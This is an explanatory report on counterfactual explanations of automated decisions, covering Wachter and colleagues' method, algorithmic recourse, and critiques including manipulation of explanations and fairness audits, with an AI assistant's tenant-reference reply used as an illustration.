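# Counterfactual explanations as accountability without disclosing a decision rule

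## The proposal and the problem it answers

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a decision would have been different if certain facts about the case had differed in a stated way. In the standard example, a bank's automated system refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells the applicant that the loan would have been approved with an income of £45,000. The applicant learns something definite about the refusal without seeing the scoring formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this as their model case in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* and proposed that organisations give such explanations to everyone their automated systems make decisions about, whether the decision is welcome or not.

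All three worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They wrote shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, began to apply in May 2018, when lawyers and computer scientists were arguing over whether it contained a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Most people in the debate took an explanation to mean an account of how the system works internally. Wachter and colleagues started instead from the person who receives the decision and may want to do something about it.

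The general form of their statement has two parts. The system returned output p because a set of variables V had the values (v₁, v₂, …). If V had instead had the values (v₁′, v₂′, …), with every other variable unchanged, the system would have returned p′. In the loan example, V contains only income, p is a refusal and p′ is an offer. V can also contain several variables, such as career and income, when a jump in income alone would be unrealistic. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that alters the outcome. Numerical optimisation can find that change once someone has decided how to measure the size of a change. But a refusal usually has several true explanations of this form, and Wachter and colleagues thought giving a few different ones was often more helpful than giving only the one with the smallest change.

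The idea draws on the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it were it false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that q explains a person's belief in p if the person would stop believing p were q false. In their example, someone believes another person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, since a different sign would have removed it, but it is no reason to trust anyone. A counterfactual explanation therefore identifies a fact without which the decision would have been different, but that fact need not justify the decision.

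Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help the person understand why the system reached the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result later under the current model. The loan statement serves all three aims to some degree. An applicant who really earns £48,000 can see that the bank holds a wrong figure. One who does earn £30,000 knows what to work towards, as long as the bank keeps its current model. An explanation can also reveal that the decision depended on race, if the smallest change found includes the applicant's race. If the change doesn't include race, the decision may still have depended on it, because an explanation can cover only some of the facts that affected the decision.

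### Four obstacles to explaining the system's logic

Wachter and colleagues saw four obstacles to explaining how the system works, two of them legal. First, on their 2017 reading, the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only once, in a recital (a passage of the preamble without binding force). The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they took to mean a general overview of the system, not an account of the individual case. Their reading predates a 2025 ruling in which the EU's highest court accepted a counterfactual explanation as one form that an adequate explanation can take. Second, they argued that even a binding right would have helped few people, because it would have covered only adverse decisions that were fully automated and had legal or similarly serious effects.

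The technical obstacle is less dated. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts, and no single weight means anything to a layperson. Wachter and colleagues' toy network, which predicted law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, had 941 weights. The large networks of the time had more than ten million, while people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. Wachter and colleagues doubted that any account of such a system's logic could be meaningful to the person concerned, let alone useful.

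The last obstacle is that the organisation may not want to explain. It has trade secrets to protect and other people's data to keep private, and it fears that applicants who know the formula will game it. Unlike the other obstacles, this is a conflict of interest, which no advance in computer science would remove. The proposal handles it by letting the bank keep its formula secret. Wachter and colleagues openly present this as a merit because it helps bridge the interests of the two sides, though a sceptical applicant might point out that the bank gives up little.

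A counterfactual explanation can explain a decision without disclosing the logic behind it. A system's decision rule is whatever fixes its output for every possible input, whether or not anyone has written it down. Let f be the bank's decision rule, x the application as submitted, and x′ the same application with the income raised to £45,000. The counterfactual explanation consists of two claims, that f(x) is a refusal and that f(x′) is an offer. Anyone who can run the system can check both by running it on x and x′. Neither claim describes the steps by which f gets from income to decision. Wachter and colleagues distinguish a system's internal logic from the dependence of its decision on external facts. Someone who knows nothing of the internal logic can still state that dependence truthfully.

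Knowing two values of f is also very far from knowing all of f. In a 2018 Oxford Internet Institute interview, *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?*, Mittelstadt imagined a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and is told that £35,000 would have been enough. The applicant might conclude that any income above £35,000 guarantees a loan. But the statement about £35,000 would still be true if the same system refused someone earning more than £40,000, which might happen because of a change in tax bracket.

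The interviewer asked the three whether they were only postponing the real question of why the system weighs things as it does. Wachter said that counterfactuals explain what happened but not why, and that the "why" remains necessary, particularly for safety. Russell thought they were a large step towards answering "why", since they identify the external facts that led to the decision, and asked what an applicant could do with an account of where the weights came from. Mittelstadt said that it depends on what "why" means, and that the time to ask why a system considers a certain kind of data is when someone designs and deploys it. These answers are somewhat at odds with the article's first aim, which is to help people understand *why* a decision was made. This matters little for a loan, because nobody needs to be told why a lender considers income. When a fact's relevance is less obvious,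 the recipient may accept that it made the difference to the decision without understanding why.

### What accountability asks for

In this report, a decision-maker is accountable to the people it affects when it owes them an answer about their own case, the answer gives them something to challenge, and giving the answer limits what the decision-maker may do next. A decision-maker can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a bank that sends every refused applicant an accurate letter, then changes its criteria weekly without telling anyone, meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but not the third.

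AI developers have begun to describe their duties in similar terms. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains why it publishes the Model Spec, its statement of how its models should behave. It argues that people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does, and to be able to question that treatment. It adds that published rules constrain change, because anyone who wants to alter a rule has to do so explicitly.

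A counterfactual explanation is weakest at constraining the decision-maker's later decisions. A bank with a published lending rule cannot depart from it unnoticed, because any applicant can compare the decision with the rule. A bank that has only told one applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough has made a claim about one case under one version of its system. The form of statement proposed in 2017 does not settle whether the bank owes that person a loan next year if they earn £45,000, or whether it owes one to a neighbour who earns £45,000 and is alike in every other respect. It gives the applicant an answer and some grounds for challenge, but any constraint on the decision-maker has to come from elsewhere.

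### Norms that nobody wrote down

The applicant in 2017 faced a bank that had a formula and kept it secret. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, may have no formula in words to disclose.

Early AI systems such as MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used rules that people had written. One rule, which Wachter and colleagues reproduce, was roughly that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is fairly strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the genus Neisseria. A doctor could read the rule to see why the program suggested Neisseria. A bank's neural network contains no written rules like this, but its designers chose a short list of inputs and a single output, so people at least know which facts it could use. A language model can take in and produce any text. Its developer trains it on a vast body of writing, then on examples and ratings of good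 and bad answers. Regularities emerge from this training. For example, the model may tend to soften bad news or avoid endorsing claims it cannot check. A learned norm is a regularity of this kind in how an AI system treats cases, which comes from training and which nobody has stated as a rule.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI companies around the world have begun to publish documents on how they intend their models to behave. Anthropic is unusually frank about what its document leaves open. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model clear rules with cultivating judgment that it can apply to the situation at hand. Askell and colleagues write that rules are more transparent and predictable and make violations easier to spot, but fail in situations that their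 drafters did not foresee. Apart from a small set of things the model should never do, Anthropic generally prefers judgment, and Askell and colleagues accept some loss of predictability, transparency and ease of evaluation as a result. They hope that the model will understand its circumstances well enough to work out any rule they might have given it. They also warn that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

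OpenAI relies more on rules than Anthropic does. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Model Spec as a set of principles of action, and Anthropic's document as stressing character and virtue. OpenAI's models still do not always behave as the Model Spec says they should, and OpenAI gives several causes. Training can lag behind a revision of the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. Training also cannot cover every situation that users bring. And a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave unexpectedly in a new kind of case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that when OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026, it again conceded that its models do not yet fully follow it.

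A developer that wanted to disclose everything could publish its principles, but these would not determine what the model does in a given case. It could also publish the weights, as some companies do. Strictly speaking, that would disclose most of the decision rule, since the weights and the procedure for running them fix how the model responds to every input. But nobody could identify a norm by reading the weights, certainly not the person who wanted to know why the model had done something. Secrecy was one of the four obstacles in 2017, and arguably the one that mattered most to the banks. It hardly matters for learned norms, whose logic is almost impossible to convey.

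This makes counterfactual explanations look more attractive for language models than they did for loans. They require a system that someone can run again on an altered case, as a language model can be, rather than a rule stated in words.

### The tenant reference

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to write a reference for a tenant and to say that the tenant always paid rent on time. The assistant writes a warm, competent letter but leaves that sentence out. When the user asks why, the assistant replies, "If you had said you were the landlord and kept the payment records, I would have included it."

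General principles do not decide this case. Askell and colleagues want Claude to find out what the user really wants, to respect the user's right to make decisions within their own life, and to be honest. They also want it to give weight to the interests of third parties, here the next landlord, who will rely on the letter. One conscientious person could start from those principles and include the sentence, because whoever signs the letter is responsible for its contents, while another could leave it out. If the assistant's choice came from anything orderly, it came from a learned norm about whose word is good enough for a factual claim.

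The reply has the form that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it goes some way towards their aims. If the reply is true, the user learns that the omission had to do with who was vouching for the payments, not with length or tone. They can object that tenants often draft references for a landlord to sign, and they know how to get the omitted sentence.

The assistant's case differs from the bank's in other ways. A loan application has a box marked "income", so it is clear what it means to change that variable and hold the others still, but a request in ordinary prose isn't divided into variables like this. The assistant's reply changes both the user's role and the existence of records, and one of these changes might have been enough alone. The reply also concerns what the user *said*. Anyone can type that they are the landlord, whereas earning another £15,000 takes effort and a bank can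 ask for payslips, so a truthful explanation also shows users how to get round the norm. Finally, the people behind the bank's statement could run the scoring system again before they wrote to the applicant, while the assistant generated its reply as text, just as it generated the letter, possibly without anyone having tried the altered request.

Even if the reply is true, and the assistant would have included the sentence for a landlord with records, the user has learned only what would have changed the outcome, not why a landlord's word should count for more than theirs or whether the next user will be treated the same way. This leaves open whether the reply gives the user an adequate reason.

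## How the smallest change is found

To tell a refused applicant what would have changed the decision, a bank must first find such a change, preferably a small one. Trying every altered application is impractical when an application contains more than a few facts. Wachter and colleagues realised that the software that trains a model can also do this search, with one substitution.

Training starts from past cases with known answers. The software measures how far the model's outputs lie from those answers and adjusts the model's weights, a little at a time, to shrink the error. The cases stay put while the weights move. To find a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues freeze the weights and move the case instead. They look for the altered case x′ that solves this problem:

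arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

As before, x is the case as submitted. The score f(x′) is what the trained model gives the altered case x′, before anyone compares it with a pass mark, and y′ is the score that would bring the desired decision. The distance function d measures how large the change from x to x′ is. The positive number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a gap between f(x′) and y′ counts. "Arg min" means the x′ that makes the whole expression as small as possible.

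The first part of the expression is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is a penalty for differing from the original application. When λ is small, the best x′ is almost the same as the original application, and the decision doesn't change. As λ grows, the penalty for missing the target increases, and the result for x′ moves closer to it. In practice, the program solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the result is close enough to the target.

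The search can also get stuck at an x′ that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it several times from random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can provide further explanations based on different facts.

The basic idea predates the 2017 article. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace it to work that Martens and Provost published in 2014 on programs that label websites as adult content. They explained a label by listing a set of words without which the program would not have applied it. The size of such a change can be measured by counting the words. Income and time in a job have no common unit, so someone has to decide how to compare them.

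### What counts as a small change

Suppose a bank grants a loan when income in pounds divided by 10,000, plus years in the current job divided by 2, comes to at least 6. An applicant earns £40,000 and has been in the job for 2 years, so the score is 4 + 1 = 5 and the bank refuses. Another £10,000 of income would raise the score to 6. So would another 2 years in the job, or £5,000 more income combined with one more year. All these changed cases lie on the decision boundary, the line between the cases the bank accepts and those it refuses.

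The simplest distance function converts the changes to a common unit and adds up their absolute values. If £10,000 counts as one year, the income change has size 1 and the job change has size 2, so the bank reports income. If £4,000 counts as one year, the income change has size 2.5 and the job change is still 2, so the bank reports time in the job. The applicant and the lending rule are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the conversion rate influences which true explanation the applicant receives.

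In the same example, raising λ brings the best altered case closer to the target score. Suppose £10,000 counts as one year and the target score is 6. With λ at 1, the best altered case has an income of £45,000, which scores only 5.5. With λ at 10 the income is £49,500, and with λ at 100 it is £49,950, which scores 5.995. The search approaches the boundary from the refused side without reaching it, so a bank would be wrong to tell the applicant that £49,950 is enough. An explanation is valid if the system decides differently when someone submits the changed case. To be sure of that, the bank has to set the target slightly past the boundary or round the figure up, then run the model again on the result.

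An advantage of adding up absolute changes is that the explanation usually mentions few facts. Each extra pound of income adds the same amount to the distance. If raising income gains the first tenth of a point with the least distance, it also gains the last tenth with the least distance, so nothing else needs to change. Euclidean (straight-line) distance squares the changes before adding them. The first small change to any fact then adds almost nothing and later ones add more, so spreading the change across several facts gives a shorter distance. With £10,000 counting as one year, the nearest acceptable case by Euclidean distance has £8,000 more income and about five more months in the job. This explanation is as true as the others, but with twenty facts instead of two, the applicant might get a list of twenty small adjustments.

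For the exchange rate, the published version of the article turns to the data. It divides the change in each fact by that fact's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all facts k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of income is the median gap between each person's income and the median income in the data. A few very rich applicants hardly affect it. The size of a change is then judged relative to how much people ordinarily differ.

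This makes the explanation depend on other people, although it looks neutral. If the MAD is £12,000 for income and 3 years for time in the job, a £4,000 change in income counts as much as one more year in the job, and the bank tells the applicant about time in the job. At a bank whose customers change jobs more often, the MAD for time in the job might be 1.2 years. A £10,000 change in income would then count as much as one year, and the same applicant, under the same lending rule, would be told about income.

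### The law-school and diabetes experiments

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with their law-school network, whose three inputs were race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be exactly average. One student in the 2017 preprint had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 30.5 and a prediction somewhat below average. The search first returned a grade average of 4.4 and an exam score of 31.2, although American grade averages normally stop at 4.0. It had used Euclidean distance on the raw numbers, so a change of one grade point counted the same as a change of one exam mark, even though grade averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens.

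Dividing each fact by its standard deviation, a common measure of spread, changed the answer for the same student to an exam score of 33.0 with the grade average left at 3.3. Before this rescaling, the answer for a student with a better than average prediction was even odder. To get an average prediction, this student would have needed a *higher* exam score, 38.2 instead of 36, and a grade average of 1.2 instead of 3.9. After the rescaling, the answer was an exam score of 32.3 and a grade average of 3.8. The model was the same throughout, so each student's answer changed only because the distance function did.

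The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and returned values such as −0.65 and 2.02. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once with race held at 1, then keeping the result closer to the student's original data. All four students in the preprint had the same race code, and none of their corrected explanations changed it. The published version uses five students, two of them Black. After rescaling, the explanations for both Black students changed race as well as the exam score. One of them would have received an average prediction if their exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and they had been coded as white.

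That is strong evidence that the network used race, but none of the preprint's four explanations indicated this. Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to uncover systematic bias than explaining individual decisions.

The published version also compares the two ways of adding up changes. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the rescaled Euclidean distance gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The sum of absolute changes, scaled by MAD, left the grade average unchanged and gave an exam score of 34.9. The second answer is easier to put in a sentence because only the exam score changes.

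A second experiment used medical records of women of Pima heritage. The network took eight facts, including age, number of pregnancies and body mass index, and returned a risk score for diabetes between 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to be different for the score to be 0.5. They used the MAD-scaled sum and kept every value within the range found in the training data. In one explanation, a woman's score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a glucose test had been 154.3. A second woman's explanation also changed only insulin, and a third's changed both insulin and glucose.

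These explanations are short and readable, as intended, and Wachter and colleagues compare them to a doctor's warning that a body mass index above 40 brings a greater risk of ill health. But nobody can directly set their insulin level to 154.3. The explanation describes how the model behaves at a nearby point but doesn't show how a person could reach it.

### When the nearest case is not a possible one

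The same kind of search can be used to fool image classifiers. An adversarial perturbation is a small alteration to a picture, often barely visible to people, that makes a model put it in an entirely different class. One standard method, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, which Wachter and colleagues call a counterfactual by another name. Adversarial methods and methods for finding counterfactual explanations differ mainly in the distance function. Adversarial methods tend to make tiny changes to very many pixels, whereas an explanation should change a few facts by amounts that a person can grasp.

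This similarity is useful because techniques for attacking image models also speed up the search for explanations, but it also means the search can produce unrealistic images. Informally, an altered image fools the model because it lies slightly outside the space of real images, where the model behaves erratically. An explanation built on such an image would be valid, since the model does classify it differently, but useless. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered case must be possible, and that this matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. They thought images needed more research before anyone could rely on counterfactual explanations there, and the same worry applies to free text.

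Keeping each value within the range of the training data rules out only some unrealistic cases. It would still allow a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, because each value is ordinary on its own. Later methods therefore often add a plausibility constraint, which requires the altered case as a whole to resemble cases in the data.

### Changing an input and acting in the world

Even a possible case can be bad advice. Suppose the applicant with £40,000 and 2 years in the job is told that £10,000 more would have been enough, finds a new job at £50,000, and applies again. Time in the current job is now zero, so the score is 5 + 0 = 5 and the bank refuses again. The applicant would have needed £60,000 in the new job. The alternative advice, to stay two more years, overstates the wait if staying brings a rise of £2,000 a year, because the applicant would then qualify after about a year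 and a half.

The bank's statement was true both times because it applied only if everything else stayed the same. Inside a model, one can easily edit a single number, but an action in the world usually changes several facts together. Shmueli and colleagues add that these explanations follow the correlations a model picked up from its training data, which may not match what causes what. A change may alter the model's prediction without improving the applicant's ability to repay.

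Wachter and colleagues left causes out deliberately. An accurate causal model, which shows how much each fact influences the others, is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. They also pointed out that people can use an explanation to check the data for mistakes. Correcting a wrong income figure changes nothing else about the applicant, so holding everything else fixed is right for that purpose. Their defence is much weaker when the aim is to show people how to get a different result later.

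### Limiting the search to actions people can take

In computer science, *recourse* is the ability to get a different decision by changing something within one's power. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, argued that a model used for loans or jobs should provide recourse, and that the 2017 method cannot show whether it does. The method may suggest changing something unchangeable, such as age, and if it finds no usable change, one may still exist. Ustun and colleagues also misread the method as considering only changes between people in the training data, when the formula lets x′ be any case.

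Their own method searches over actions. An action a is a list of changes to the facts in x, and the task is to find the cheapest action that brings approval:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The set A(x) contains the actions open to a person with facts x. It includes no changes to age or marital status. Some facts can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and others only in whole steps, such as the number of credit cards a person holds. Ustun and colleagues consider only linear models, which add up weighted facts, as in the loan example. For these models, a technique called integer programming either finds the action that requires the smallest change or proves that no action would work, in under a tenth of a second in their tests. A person with no such action will be refused for as long as their circumstances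 and the model stay the same.

In the audits, the cost of an action is the largest shift it requires in any single fact, measured in percentiles of the population. If the lowest-cost action has a cost of 0.25, the person has to move at least one fact by 25 percentiles, for example from the 50th percentile to the 75th.

Ustun and colleagues audited credit models this way, first on data about 30,000 people. Making a model use fewer facts had little effect on its accuracy, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was a fact recording whether the person had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which no one can undo. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with whether the person defaulted recently. In a second audit, they left people under 35 out of the training data to imitate lenders that have few records of young borrowers. The median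 cost for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 when the training data included them.

An approved list of actions doesn't guarantee sensible advice. In sample results that Ustun and colleagues print for a 28-year-old, one of the listed changes is to have one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. Presumably the model had picked up a quirk in the data, and the recommended change reflects it. Ustun and colleagues also warn that a person may follow the advice exactly and still be turned down because they unknowingly changed another fact that the model uses. The lender could list the facts that must stay the same or build a margin into the advice. For models that aren't linear, the researchers' method can approximate the decision boundary near the applicant, but it can no longer prove that the applicant has no recourse.

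### Following an action through its effects

The formula above still adds the action to the facts as if nothing else changed. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates the problem with a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, so this applicant is $25,000 short. Holding everything else fixed, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this population save 30% of their salary, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. That brings the total to exactly $225,000, so the salary rise in the usual explanation is two and a half times as large as necessary.

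To calculate this, they need a structural causal model, a set of equations that say how each fact depends on the others and on unobserved circumstances. Here the equation is balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U covers everything else that affects this person's savings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out U from the facts. The applicant has $25,000, and 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, so U is $2,500.
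2. Set salary to its new value, $85,000.
3. Recalculate what depends on it. The new balance is $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The search is then for the easiest action whose consequences would win approval, instead of the nearest approved case. Karimi and colleagues prove that an action copied directly from a counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if the facts it changes don't affect any others. In their example of outright failure, a model recommends a higher field to rice farmers. Higher ground is cooler, by about 1°C per 100 metres, so the predicted yield may not improve.

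The approach also separates facts that a person can act on directly from facts that can change, but not through direct action. Nobody can directly raise their credit score, for example, but it may rise when they save more. In a test on German credit records, the nearest counterfactual explanation for one 32-year-old man in effect required him to be 38. The causal method suggested waiting one year and asking for $800 less. For 50 refused applicants, the older approach recommended actions that took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These differences are real only if the causal equations, which Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data themselves, are roughly right.

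### Advice without a known causal model

The main weakness of causal recourse is that it depends on equations that people can rarely know. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved that without the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action with knock-on effects will work, however much data they collect. The proof uses two causal models that make the same predictions for every possible observation and experiment, but different predictions about what would have happened to one particular person. Telling the models apart would require seeing the same person both with and without the change. Karimi and colleagues therefore look for actions that will probably work, either by averaging over many plausible equations or by estimating how the action affects similar people on average.

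Even that assumes one knows which facts influence which. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, give the example of a mortgage applicant with savings and debts. The data may not show whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving, and the smallest change that works on one assumption fails on the other. A slightly larger change, to both savings and debts, works either way. But for some people no change works on every assumption, so Li and colleagues tested a looser requirement, that the change work on a chosen share of them. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, this raised the number of people who received advice from 341 to 436 but lowered the number for whom the advice worked from 251 to 184, so the success rate among those advised fell from 74% to 42%. A lender that counted only how many people it had advised would have seen an improvement.

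Circumstances can also change before a person reapplies, which adds further uncertainty. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, compare recourse to retaking an exam. A student who failed is told to attend office hours and try again in two weeks. The student's ability will be much the same by then, but their sleep and stress may differ. Earlier causal methods calculate what would have happened on the first attempt, with the same sleep and stress, but the student wants to know about the second. Plečko and colleagues treat the attempts as separate and estimate how closely they are related, where possible from records of people who tried twice.

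People also differ in what they can do. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) have people say in advance which facts they cannot change and which they would find hard to change. Respecting those limits could make the recommendations substantially less likely to work, because some people had no good option left. It also showed that recourse was harder for some social groups than for others, a difference that had been hidden when a single list of changeable facts was used for everyone.

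All these methods look for changes that would produce a favourable decision, whether or not they make the person deserve it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company whose model favours software engineers with a master's degree or frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected applicant could earn the degree or run a tool that posts trivial updates every day. If many choose the tool, GitHub activity stops indicating skill, the company's next model gives it no weight, and the advice no longer works. König and colleagues therefore recommend only actions that change the real outcome, here the applicant's skill. In their experiments, this advice held up much better after the model was retrained. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also traces how advice affects the real outcome,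 and looks for a policy that stays stable as people respond to it. It assumes a known causal model, which Wachter and colleagues had hoped to avoid needing.

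## Who chooses among several true explanations

A refusal usually has many true counterfactual explanations, and someone has to choose which of them the applicant sees. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much freedom this choice allows. They trained two models on each of 40 data sets and used ten published search methods to explain 200 decisions by each model. For the average decision, 99.6% of the facts in the data were missing from at least one of the explanations, so anyone free to choose among the ten methods could leave out almost any fact. This is partly because a short explanation leaves out most facts anyway. Including a particular fact was harder, since only about 62% of facts appeared in at least one explanation.

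In one case, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow would earn less than $50,000 a year. According to one method, a capital gain of $8,614 would have changed the prediction. Another method changed her age to 50 and her capital gain to $28,533. A third changed her age to 39, her sex to male, her marital status to never married, her education to a master's degree, and her family relationship to "wife". All three sets of changes alter the model's output. If this were a loan decision and the bank preferred not to discuss sex, it could send her the first explanation.

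### Four assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, asked what must be true for the chosen explanation to help the person who receives it. Their critique also covers principal reasons, the short list of main factors that US credit law requires a lender to give after a refusal. In both cases, the lender gives a few facts and withholds the rest. Barocas and his co-authors found four assumptions that people who recommend either kind of explanation rarely defend.

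The first is that a change in a fact corresponds to something a person can do. Their main example is the new job described earlier, which raises an applicant's income but resets their length of employment. They also point out that actions take time. Suppose either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job would have been enough. If getting a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. Someone who needs credit now and can quickly earn more should hear about income instead, even though both explanations are true for both people.

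The second assumption is that the training data alone can show how a change in one fact compares with a change in another. Two lenders with different customers could then give the same applicant different explanations, as in the earlier example. Barocas and colleagues object that neither lender's scale has anything to do with the applicant. The applicant cares about how much money, effort or time a change would take, and this varies from person to person. Extra shifts may be easy for one applicant and nearly impossible for another who looks after a sick parent.

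Third, the explanation covers the decision in isolation from the rest of the person's life. An applicant who is about to change jobs for better health insurance would be foolish to stay because a bank recommended longer employment. A higher income would help with many things besides credit, so it may be worth pursuing even if another change is smaller by the bank's distance function.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to yes-or-no outcomes. In practice, lenders retrain their models regularly. A model is monotonic if changing a fact in the recommended direction never hurts the applicant, but a credit model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. An applicant who followed advice to stay longer could then stay too long. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. Barocas and colleagues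 imagine a careful borrower who wants a loan only at a low rate. The lender tells her that she could qualify by earning more, without reducing her debt, but this is true only of a high-interest loan. A low rate might require something quite different, and she may conclude that the high rate is the only one on offer.

Some of these problems have technical remedies. A lender can force its model to be monotonic, state the interest rate that an explanation refers to, and use causal methods to trace an action's effects. But improving the model will not show the lender how hard a change would be for a particular applicant or what else is going on in their life.

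### What the easiest change leaves out

Suppose the bank from the earlier example gives applicants one point per £10,000 of income and half a point per year in the job, and lends to those who score at least 6. Its model also deducts one point from applicants of a certain ethnic group. An applicant from this group with an income of £50,000 and two years in the job scores 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, and the bank refuses the loan. An applicant outside the group with the same income and years in the job would score 6 and get the loan.

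The bank can truthfully tell this applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned £10,000 more. This is fine as advice, because she can try to earn more but can't change her ethnicity. However, she will probably conclude that her income was the problem, even though the same income was enough for everyone else. To challenge the decision, she would need to know that the bank would have approved her if she had belonged to another ethnic group.

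Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations which favour the easiest change can hide the role of something like race and mislead people into thinking they controlled the outcome. The recourse methods described earlier make this worse because they search only among actions that a person can take, so they will never report ethnicity, however much it mattered. That restriction is right for giving advice, but the resulting explanation can't be relied on to show whether the bank discriminated. A regulator could require the bank to check for discrimination separately, by running the model again with only the applicant's ethnicity changed. This would expose the deducted point, though it would miss a model that penalised certain postcodes instead.

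### Guessing what is good for the applicant

Explanations are supposed to give people back some control over decisions about them. Yet to choose a helpful one, a bank has to guess what the applicant is able and willing to do. It would guess better if it knew about their health, family and plans to study, some of which it could gather from social media. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the bank would have to intrude on people's private lives to respect their choices. People might also hide or change their friendships if they knew that a lender was looking at who their friends were.

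They admit that giving up privacy does not always make people less free. Clients tell lawyers very private things and let them make important decisions, and hardly anyone regards this as a loss of autonomy. But lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, which lenders generally do not owe to applicants.

Without that duty, the bank can also choose the explanation that suits it. For example, it has to decide which interest rate the explanation should aim at, and it could pick the most profitable one. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe other possible motives. A company that would rather not employ older people could tell them to make nearly impossible changes, while giving younger applicants small, practical suggestions. An employer could tell an applicant that knowing Python would have got them an interview, and show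 a paid advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. These scenarios are imagined, but none requires the company to lie. It only has to switch search methods, adjust a method's settings or, if the method has a random element, rerun it until it returns a convenient explanation.

The bank may also prefer to explain nothing. Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, modelled a lender that gains from each repaid loan and loses from each default. Refused applicants can either make a recommended change or falsely report the details of someone who qualifies. Each explanation helps honest applicants improve but also shows dishonest ones what to copy. In many of the cases studied, the lender did best by withholding advice from most or all applicants, and the burden often fell more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Subsidies that made real improvement cheaper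 led the lender to give more advice. A law that regulates the content of explanations but lets lenders decide who receives one could therefore leave many applicants with no explanation.

### A model built to pass an audit

Auditors can use counterfactual explanations to check whether a model treats groups equally. They compare the average size of the change that refused men and refused women would need to be accepted. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest company could build a model that passes this test even though members of one group could be accepted after much easier changes.

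Slack and colleagues exploited the search's tendency to get stuck on a large change when a smaller one exists. The usual methods start from the applicant's own details, and where they get stuck depends on the starting point. The researchers trained models so that a search from the real details got stuck on a large change for everyone, but a search from slightly altered details found a small one. In one example, the alteration was half a year added to or taken off a man's age. The company would make the alteration only for members of the group it favours, and the auditor, who starts from the real details, would never see the smaller changes that group receives.

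Slack and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they looked for one small alteration to apply to everyone in the favoured group, and trained the model to approve refused members of that group once their details had been altered, while staying accurate on the real data. In the second, they kept the alteration fixed and adjusted the model further so that the average recommended change was similar in size for both groups when the search started from real details, but much smaller for the favoured group when it started from altered ones.

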